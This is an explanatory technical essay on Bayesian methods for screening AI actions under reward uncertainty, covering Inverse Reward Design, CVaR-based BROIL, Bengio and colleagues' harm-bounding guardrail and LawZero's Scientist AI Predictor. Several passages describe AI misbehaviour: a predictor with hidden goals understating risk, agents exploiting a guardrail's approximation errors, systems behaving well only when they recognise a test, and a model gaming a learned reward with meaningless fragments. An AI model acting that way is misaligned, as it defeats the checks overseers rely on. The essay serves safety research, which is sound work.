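Learning the centroid exactly takes little data when the expert is optimal. Suppose the expert visits 100 states, each with a probability of at least 10% per demonstration, and the demonstrations are long enough to reach them all. Then 77 demonstrations recover the centroid with 95% confidence.

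Lazzati and Metelli planned with the centroid on 10 × 10 grids where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction to the one in the expert's environment. The resulting policies mostly replayed the expert's actions. That is a reasonable default for imitation, but the centroid is of little use for screening because it doesn't distinguish harmless untried actions from disastrous ones in a familiar state.

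### Treating a written reward function as evidence

Developers often have a second kind of evidence, a reward function that someone wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environment the designer had in mind.

Suppose the developers wrote R1 = g while thinking of folders in which every file had a backup. R2 and R3 would have produced the same behaviour there, so the choice of R1 is no evidence against either. An agent that takes R1 literally carries out B, while one that considers where R1 came from keeps the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and remains uncertain about the missing penalties. If the developers had written g while looking at folders full of files without backups, leaving out the penalty would have been strong evidence against R2.

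The formal model assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true feature weights and v the weights that the designer wrote. Let φ_v be the average feature totals of an agent that follows v in training. The probability of the designer writing v is

P(v | w) = exp(βw · φ_v) / Z(w)

where β now measures the designer's skill and Z(w) adds up exp(βw · φ_v′) over every v′ that the designer could have written. Multiplying by the prior on w gives the posterior, as before.

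Z(w) is hard to compute because each term requires planning a whole policy for a different written reward function, and there may be infinitely many. Z(w) also depends on w, so it doesn't cancel when a sampler compares two candidates. Dropping it would make a candidate that gives a high score to all behaviour seem likely for no good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

The first method draws a limited sample of written reward functions, plans for each one and adds up the results. Including a term for the candidate w itself improved the estimate. The second method sums over paths through the training environment instead of reward functions, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out how it would behave in training under v, then treats that behavior as if it had observed an expert demonstrate it β times.

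### Lavaland

To test this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: targets, dirt, grass and lava. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but never thinks of lava when writing the reward function. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

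In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for lava. No lava appears in training, so every weight on that feature produces the same training behaviour, and the posterior over that weight stays broad. In a second version, the robot has two sensors that agree throughout training. In testing, one sensor registers lava as grass and the other registers it as a target. Any split of the reward between the two sensors would have worked equally well in training, so the robot can't tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on.

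A harder version removes the lava feature. Each cell instead produces 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer values a target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and fits a linear reward function to 1,000 sample readings from those three terrains. Because the samples include no lava, the function gives lava readings an arbitrary score, which may well be high.

In all these versions, the robot draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case score among them. This method avoided lava much better than following the written reward literally, and the version with 50 raw readings performed much like the simple ones. All the methods did worse when the designer trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and then attached rewards to the labels. With this classifier, each lava cell had some chance of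 being mistaken for a target, and one such mistake was enough to mislead the robot.

This planner combines weights with a veto, since a candidate can block a path only if the sampler draws that candidate. With 20 draws for the file-cleaning agent, the sample misses R3 about 12% of the time and R4 about 98% of the time. Sampling therefore usually removes far-fetched objections, but it occasionally removes one from a candidate with a 10% weight.

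Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the planner was substantially more robust when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of over the whole path. This is probably because no single sampled reward function then has to score every terrain badly at once. The choice of reference point, the behaviour that scores zero, also mattered. If one of two actions scores zero under every reward function, the planner picks the other only when every sampled function prefers it, which is the any-veto rule with the first action as the default. They regard this as a flaw when the zero is an accident of how someone encoded the features, but a screen compares actions with a default deliberately. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in training.

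Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution is indiscriminate, since the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this.

### From weights to a verdict

A screen can turn posterior weights into a decision in several ways, and on the file-cleaning example three natural rules disagree.

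| Rule | A | B | C | Actions that pass | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, at least 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | A, B, C | B |
| Probability of harm, at most 20% | 0% | 30% | 10% | A, C | C |
| Average over the worst 30%, at least 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.7 | A | A |

The preferred action for the first two rules is the one with the highest posterior mean among those that pass.

The posterior mean accepts every action and ranks B highest, because a 70% chance of gaining 8 points outweighs a 30% chance of losing 2. If the weights are correct and the reward functions share a common scale, this is the right answer for an agent whose only goal is to do well on average. But the mean gives no special protection against harm, since enough freed space can always outweigh it. It can also be too cautious, because an absurd candidate can still veto an action if its penalty is large enough.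 If R4 penalised Tuesday deletions by 5,000 points instead of 50, A's average would fall to −3, even though R4's weight is only 0.001.

Limiting the probability of harm avoids that problem, because the size of a penalty doesn't affect which actions pass. But the rule passes C, which would wreck something important if R3 is true. C would still pass if its score under R3 were −15 million.

The third rule accounts for both the plausibility of a harm and its size. It sorts an action's scores from worst to best and averages those that make up the worst 30% of the posterior weight. For B, R2 fills the whole 30%, so the average is −2. For C, R3 supplies 10% at −15 and the remaining 20% comes from candidates that score 5, so the average is (0.1 × −15 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.3, or about −1.7.

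The percentage sets where the rule falls between the other positions. At 100% the rule is the posterior mean. At 10% or less it blocks the same actions as the any-veto rule applied to R1, R2 and R3. At 40%, B averages 0.5 and C exactly 0, so both pass. The trusted examples don't determine whether 30% or 40% is right, so the developers must choose based on how much risk they will accept.

### Optimising against the worst tail

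The second and third rules use measures known in finance as value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR). An action's value at risk at level α is the highest score it reaches with probability at least α. Capping the probability of harm at 20% means requiring a value at risk of at least zero at level 0.8. CVaR is the average score over the worst 1 − α of the distribution. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) builds a planner on CVaR, partly because it accounts for rare catastrophes that value at risk ignores. CVaR is also much easier to compute, since finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

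For any set of weighted candidates, CVaR is

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of (σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α))

X is the score under a candidate drawn from the posterior, E is the average over the posterior, and (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of a threshold σ, or zero if X is at least σ. For C with α = 0.7, the best threshold is 5. Only R3 falls short, by 20 points with weight 0.1, so the average shortfall is 2 and the result is 5 − 2/0.3, again about −1.7.

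Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, chooses the policy with the highest value of

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between average performance and caution. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.7, A scores 2, B 1.5 and C about 0.7. A is still the best choice, but a screen that used this formula with a limit of zero would now pass all three. For whole policies, the problem remains a linear program.

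The first test of BROIL used a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the agent can replace parts or do nothing, and doing nothing costs little on average but carries a growing risk of a very large cost. The test used 2,000 sampled reward functions and measured risk by the worst 1% of outcomes. The policy with λ = 1 never replaced parts. The policy with λ = 0 always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Policies with λ between these values gave up a little average performance for a large improvement in the worst outcomes.

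In a second test, the agent saw one demonstration that kept to the white cells of a grid and avoided the red ones. It then had to start from a corner the demonstration hadn't covered, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. BROIL can score a policy either by its reward alone or by its margin over the demonstrator under the same reward function, much as a screen compares an action with its default action. With the margin and λ = 0, the agent avoided red cells altogether. Without the margin, it took a shortcut through one red cell even at the most cautious setting, because some sampled reward functions also penalized white cells, so a long detour scored poorly under them.

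BROIL beat a worst-case method descended from Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship learning on both average and tail performance. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the comparison tests the optimiser but assumes the posterior is correct. Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the approach to policy-gradient training, which improves a policy through many small adjustments. The paper explains why a policy can be compared with the demonstrator without having to copy it. If a state is very likely to be bad under the posterior, the safest policy visits that state less often than the demonstrator did. The policy imitates the demonstrator only where the posterior leaves substantial uncertainty.

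### Larger problems and language models

BROIL's linear program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states. That excludes the time needed to generate the posterior samples, which is usually the bottleneck. With demonstrations, each new candidate reward function requires another round of planning to determine what an optimal expert would have done, and a single round can take hours or days in complex tasks.

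*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) removes the planning by using a different kind of trusted example. People state which of two demonstrations is better, and the probability of their answer depends only on the total score that a candidate reward function gives each one. The method, Bayesian REX, draws tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a consumer laptop. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), it produced 200,000 samples for each test on five Atari games. The resulting agents played better than the demonstrators, and on three of the five games they also beat a method that learns only the best-fitting reward function, so weighting a set of candidates need not reduce performance.

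*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar inference to language models of up to 8 billion parameters, aiming to recover the goal behind a model's training from its outputs. The researchers first trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward function. Each example paired continuations of the same prompt from the trained and original models, with the trained model's version labelled as better. The candidates were linear reward functions over the language model's internal features, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for the feature weights. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the posterior for each weight instead of sampling. They did this in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

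The average reward function scored the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. On a separate test of helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

Bou and colleagues emphasize how much the posterior narrowed. Their measure of its log volume was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, although accuracy hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They take this as evidence that successive rounds resolve the ambiguity. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are processed in one batch or five, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from the approximation. If it comes from the approximation, the added confidence would be unjustified.

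A more practical test used the average reward function to train the original model again. When the average was taken over the first-round posterior, the model learned to exploit it by producing meaningless fragments, such as "Edit. And", that contained no toxic words. With posteriors from later rounds, the text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. An agent trained on the average over a posterior that is still wide can therefore satisfy it in ways nobody wanted, even if the same average ranks ordinary text fairly well.

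Bou and colleagues also measured the variance of the candidates' scores for each text. It correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how unusual the text's features were. Most of this correlation follows from the algebra, since under a linear reward function with independent uncertain weights, the variance grows with the square of each feature's distance from its average.

A more informative test inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how well each signal separated the affected outputs from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average reward function 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance 0.86 to 0.88. The posterior mean discards the variance, but a rule based on the probability of harm or the worst tail can use it.

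## The case for a veto limited to the most plausible candidates

Averaging can override the one candidate that is right, as when R1 and R3 outweigh R2 on proposal B. The any-veto rule avoids this, but it lets R4 block every clean-up on a Tuesday. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule between the two, in which a candidate keeps its veto only while its posterior weight is large enough compared with the weights of more plausible candidates.

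They compare the problem to one facing a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if that expert is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right expert's, so acting on it never understates the harm that expert predicts. This is the same argument as the one for letting any member veto an action. But if some members are much less credible than others, the committee should take that into account, and posterior weights measure credibility.

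### Theories that predict harm

The candidates in this work are theories of the world, and reward functions are one special case. A theory assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and a probability of harm to each possible action. R2 becomes a theory when the developers combine it with a world model and a formula for how the operator chooses. It then predicts the operator's decisions and assigns a 100% chance of harm to any action that scores below the default.

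Theories can also disagree about facts. The file-cleaning screen failed when its only world model left out the fact that a file in B had no backup. If one candidate theory includes that fact, the screen can still flag B.

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event. Their screen, which they call a guardrail, blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is above a limit. Like the earlier cap on the probability of harm, the guardrail ignores the size of a loss unless the developers define harm as a loss above some size. The system also needs data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves collecting such data to future work.

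Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for checking each action as it comes up, because safety tests are only spot checks. A system that passes them may still be dangerous, since real use can differ from the test conditions and the system may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

### When observations are independent

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the true theory has nonzero prior weight. Under these conditions, the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, so it eventually overtakes every rival for good.

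From then on, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it gives for the action, then use the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. This estimate is safe because it is always at least as high as the true theory's harm probability.

In the proof, each theory has a weight p and a harm probability h. The true theory is t, and c is the theory with the largest product ph.

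p_t h_c ≥ p_c h_c, because the true theory has the largest weight

p_c h_c ≥ p_t h_t, because c has the largest product

Together these give p_t h_c ≥ p_t h_t, and dividing by p_t leaves h_c ≥ h_t.

If every candidate gives harm a probability of either 0 or 1, as R1 to R4 do, this rule blocks exactly what the any-veto rule blocks, because every candidate that predicts harm has a product above zero and the rest have a product of zero. Weights matter when some probabilities fall between 0 and 1. Suppose R4 has a weight of 0.001 and gives proposal A a 100% chance of harm on a Tuesday, while R1 gives it a 1% chance. R1's product is about 0.006 and R4's is 0.001, so the guardrail uses R1's estimate of 1%, and A passes if the limit is 5%.

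The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Each observation increases the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by the same amount on average. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two theories predict the data. The divergence is zero for R1, R2 and R3 in folders of backed-up files, so the assumption that all theories predict different observations fails.

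Independence is also unrealistic for an agent that learns. As it learns, it changes its behaviour, and so changes what it observes next.

### Why the true theory rarely loses much weight

If the data are not independent, the true theory may never have the highest posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that its posterior weight is still unlikely to fall far below its prior weight, however long the agent runs. To show this, they track the inverse of the posterior weight, W = 1/p_t, which rises when the evidence is misleading.

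Suppose the next observation is z, and theory i gives it probability P_i(z). By Bayes' rule, the new value of W is

Σ_i p_i P_i(z) / (p_t P_t(z))

Since the true theory generates the data, the average new value weights each z by P_t(z). This cancels the P_t(z) in the denominator and leaves

Σ_z Σ_i p_i P_i(z) / p_t = 1/p_t

The double sum equals 1 because each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights. The average new value of W is therefore the same as the current one, unless the true theory rules out an observation that a rival allows. In that case, the observation drops out of the sum and the average is lower. W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

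The operator's answer about proposal B illustrates the cancellation. Suppose R2 is true and the operator chooses by the noisy formula with β = 0.5. R2 has a weight of 0.3, so W starts at 3.33. The operator refuses B with probability 0.73, which lowers W to 1.06, or approves it with probability 0.27, which raises W to 9.52. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is again 3.33.

Ville's inequality then limits the probability that W ever climbs far. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can profit from on average. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it after that rise, which contradicts the assumption.

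If W rises twentyfold, the true theory's weight falls twentyfold. So there is at least a 95% probability that the weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior value. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior at any future time step.

An example with two theories shows that no stronger guarantee of this form is possible. The true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of δ, its rival gives it a probability of 1, and both predict fair coin flips afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory's prior was small, the true theory loses nearly all the weight that the guarantee allows it to lose. No later observation can restore that weight, because both theories give it the same probability.

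### From a weight to a veto

The limit on lost weight gives a first bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is no higher than the largest product of a theory's weight and the harm probability it assigns, divided by the product of δ and the true theory's prior. But this bound is often useless. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 0.3, the divisor is 0.015. A theory with a weight of 0.6 that gives an action a 3% chance of harm produces a bound of 120%.

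Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by having the guardrail build a small set of theories, which they call I^α, and giving those theories a full veto.

1. It ranks the theories by posterior weight, from highest to lowest.
2. For each theory, it adds up the weights of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It keeps the theory if its own weight is at least α times that total.

The guardrail then blocks the action if the harm probability is above the limit under any theory in the set.

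For the file-cleaning agent, R1 makes up all of its total, R2 makes up a third (0.3 of 0.9), and R3 makes up a tenth (0.1 of 1). The table shows the effect of three values of α. Its last three columns give the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the true candidate keeps its veto forever.

| α | Candidates kept | Actions that pass | If R1 is true | If R2 is true | If R3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
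| 0.5 | R1 | A, B, C | 17% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.2 | R1, R2 | A, C | 67% | 33% | no guarantee |
| 0.05 | R1, R2, R3 | A | 92% | 83% | 50% |

The percentages come from the last step of the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than this bound, the true theory's weight always stays above α. The running total never exceeds 1, so the true theory always passes the test in step 3, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability.

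The set is always finite, even if there are infinitely many theories, because each new member raises the running total of probability by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and that total cannot exceed 1. With α = 0.05 and a leading theory whose probability is 0.6, at most 10 theories can have a veto.

The theorem depends on the true theory's prior weight, but developers don't know which theory is true, so in practice they have to choose the least plausible theory they still want to protect. Protecting R3 with 95% confidence requires an α below 0.005. That would still exclude R4, whose weight of 0.001 is too small, so A could go ahead on Tuesdays. Protecting R4 with the same confidence would require an α below 0.00005, and then R4 would block A again.

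The verdicts also depend on how finely the developers divide the candidates. Suppose they replace R2 with ten versions that have slightly different penalties for lost files, each with a weight of 0.03. With α = 0.2, none of the ten is included in the set, so B passes, although candidates with a combined weight of 0.3 rate it as harmful. A cap of 20% on the total probability of harm would still block B. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee for each version is weaker because each has a smaller prior.

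New evidence can remove a veto too. If the operator refuses B and β is 0.5, R3's weight falls to 0.008. With α = 0.05, only R2 stays in the set, so C passes even though the operator has said nothing about shared settings. If R3 were true, this would rarely happen, because the operator would refuse B only about 2% of the time. But if the developers' real wishes are g − 10u − 20s, we would expect the operator to refuse B, and the guarantee doesn't apply because that function is not among the three candidates.

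### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms, a standard problem known as a bandit. Each arm has 10 features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determines which features earn reward. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

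The machine explodes and the episode ends if a single reward exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the average reward that the best arm offers in a typical episode. Too much reward therefore causes harm, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. The agent prefers arms with high expected reward, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

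The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the probability of harm.

| Guardrail | Harm probability it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | That of the true theory | Almost no deaths with a low limit, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths with a low limit, frequent deaths with a higher one, and usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
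| Largest product | That of the theory with the largest weight times harm probability | Very cautious, much like the I^α guardrail with a small α |
| I^α | The highest in the set | Strongly dependent on α |

Agents died under a limit of 0.1 even when the risk was known perfectly. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. A limit on each action therefore has to be much stricter than the risk the developers would accept for a whole task.

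With α near 0, the I^α guardrail rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and deaths were frequent. Accepting more arms increased the reward up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1 and a high α, early deaths began to reduce it. With α in the middle, the guardrail performed about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the limited veto to simple averaging on performance alone.

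The equal starting weights may be part of the reason. Before the first pull, all 1,024 lists are tied, so with α = 0.1 the set contains only 10 of them, and the program's tie-breaking order determines which 10. The true list also starts with a weight of only 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001, and 95% confidence would require an α below about 0.00005.

In a separate test of the bound, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of α, the highest harm probability in the set exceeded the true one far more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, this estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where a guardrail matters least.

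This was also an easy case for a Bayesian guardrail, because the program could calculate every posterior weight exactly and the true list was always among the candidates.

### What stands in the way of a real guardrail

A program can check each of 1,024 theories at every step. There are far more theories about the real world, and a single complete theory may be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems that follow from this.

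One proposal is to estimate the posterior by amortised inference, training a neural network in advance so that it can give quick estimates later. Each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail also has to search for a plausible theory that predicts harm. It could do this by sampling theories in a way that favours the most likely ones. Finding I^α is much harder than estimating the posterior, but the bound that uses only the posterior is the one that can exceed 100%.

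The guardrail might use partial theories instead of complete ones, much as people consider a risky decision by imagining a few ways it could go wrong. The paper does not yet provide a bound for this case. It also leaves open how to turn a rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability, though it suggests keeping several interpretations of the rule and weighting them like any other theories.

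Approximation errors are a particular concern because the agent may learn to exploit them. An agent that proposes many actions could find those whose risk the network underestimates. The theorem doesn't cover this, since it assumes exact posterior weights.

Bengio nevertheless sees an advantage in depending on computation. With more of it, the estimates can approach the exact posterior even without more data. Greater computing power would then make the guardrail more reliable, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe it increases the danger.

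### LawZero's argument for an honest predictor

A neural network that estimates harm might have goals of its own, and could then deliberately underestimate the risk of actions that serve them. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI to avoid this problem. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the Predictor with current assistants, which are trained to please users and so learn to care about the effects of their answers.

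In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

The training data present measurements and proven theorems as facts, but present most text as a record that a certain person said something at a certain time. The Predictor has to explain why the person said it, and one possible explanation is that the statement is true. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the goals people express in it.

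Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. The only training target is the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data. The paper calls this property consequence invariance and defines it through symmetries between possible futures. If two futures are symmetric and the prior treats them alike, training must not favour a Predictor that leads to one over a Predictor that leads to the other.

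In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing a prediction changes the chance of each move. A Predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number towards 5 by predicting "up" below 5 and "down" above it. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant could not do this, because any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. The property doesn't rule out all steering, because such a Predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

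### The new guardrail has no veto

The 2026 guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer, much as a screen compares a proposal with the default action. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

The guardrail's harm estimate comes from the whole posterior, so no individual theory has a veto. In this respect, the guardrail is more like the posterior average in the bandit experiment than I^α. But when the background risk is low, the log-odds scale can give a minority theory a lot of influence.

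Suppose the file-cleaning agent has a 1% chance of causing harm if it does nothing, 10% if it carries out C and 30% if it carries out B. The log-odds rise by 2.4 for C and 3.7 for B, so a threshold of 3 blocks only B. If the risk from doing nothing is 0.01% instead, the log-odds rise by 7.0 for C, and the same threshold blocks C as well.

### How the 2026 theorem works

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system never answered. The proof sorts Predictors into bands with similar training error and shows that

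probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors is dangerous at the start and training multiplies this by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

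The argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

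They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A network that fails to recognise slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, so the true share could be vastly larger. They accept in the appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if changes that barely affect the training error also produce the relevant errors.

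C_bad is similarly uncertain. Consequence invariance removes any direct incentive to become dangerous, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if they share some feature that it rewards. The theorem assumes that this effect has a limit. According to the paper, nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

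A simpler result does not use C_bad or R_shell. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result does not apply to Predictors partway through training, which is why the main theorem covers every training step.

### What the argument assumes and leaves out

Both versions require that the exact posterior, when used behind the guardrail, be safe over a whole period of use. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The bandit with a limit of 0.1 failed for the same reason.

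The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's predictions, which may differ from what would really happen. If the posterior gives R3 a weight of 10% and R3 is true, a Predictor that reports 10% counts as honest by this standard, even if the guardrail then lets C through. The I^α theorem bounds the harm under the true theory, but it assumes that the posterior weights are already available, whereas the theorem about the Predictor addresses how to obtain them.

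The 2026 argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor or several Predictors that interact. The guardrail analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong in an emergency.

Much of the design remains unbuilt. The paper lists what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Developers would also have to train the proposed Predictor from scratch on the converted data. Fine-tuning an existing language model could give some evidence about the approach, but the safety argument was not written for that case.

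Bengio, Richardson and colleagues report no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing power. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

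## The case for using ensembles of trained reward models

The limited veto depends on posterior weights, which nobody can calculate for all the reward functions that a large neural network could represent. Developers of language models can instead train an ensemble of reward models on the same trusted comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The ensemble is a small sample of the reward functions that fit the examples, and its members normally have equal weight.

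An ensemble needs no prior and no list of candidates, and it can score any text. But it only works if separate training runs produce different mistakes.

### The comparison loss

The trusted examples are usually pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

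Here r is the reward model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 point gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For two options, this is the same as the noisy choice formula with β = 1. Training adjusts r to minimise the comparison loss

L(r) = −average of log P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ the rejected one. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and a pair in which the preferred response leads by 3 points adds only 0.05.

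The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes the minimum or median score of an ensemble meaningless, since one member may have the lowest score only because its constant is low. They add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A screen avoids the problem if it subtracts each model's score for a default response to the same prompt before combining the scores.

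### Making the members differ

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Developers give it a new output layer that produces a single score, then fine-tune it on the comparisons. Pretraining and fine-tuning both involve random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed.

The ensembles that take the least compute to train vary only the fine-tuning seed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses ensembles of this kind, whose members differ only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Varying the pretraining seed as well changes much more, but each member then needs its own pretrained model. Members can also be trained on different subsets of the comparisons, but Coste and colleagues decided against this because reward models trained on less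 data performed worse.

None of these methods directly rewards the members for disagreeing, which is a problem in the file-cleaning case. Suppose each member is a linear reward function with random starting weights, and the developers train it on comparisons between clean-ups like the two trusted examples. Both u and s are zero in every comparison, so training never changes the weights on lost files and changed settings. If those weights start between −0.1 and 0.1, and one gigabyte is worth one point, every member scores B between 7.9 and 8.1, so even an ensemble of a hundred members would contain nothing like R2.

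### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores of k members:

- the mean, (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ
- the minimum, which is the any-veto rule if the screen blocks negative scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The table shows several of these rules applied to R1, R2 and R3, treated as an equally weighted ensemble.

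| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | −2.0 | −15.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.0 | −0.05 | −11.1 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 2.0 | 2.4 | −10.6 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | −6.4 | −46.1 |

C's average was positive when R3's weight was 0.1. Here it is negative because equal weighting raises R3's weight to one third.

The variance penalty can block an action that every member rates above the default. If three members score an action at 2, 10 and 12, the mean is 8 and the variance is 18.7, so the penalized score with λ = 0.5 is −1.3, even though the members disagree only about how good the action is. The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

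### Best-of-n selection as a screen

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model or ensemble scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This form of screening compares the responses with one another instead of with a default action, so it always lets one through, even if all n are harmful. Developers can prevent that by adding a safe default, such as a refusal, to the options.

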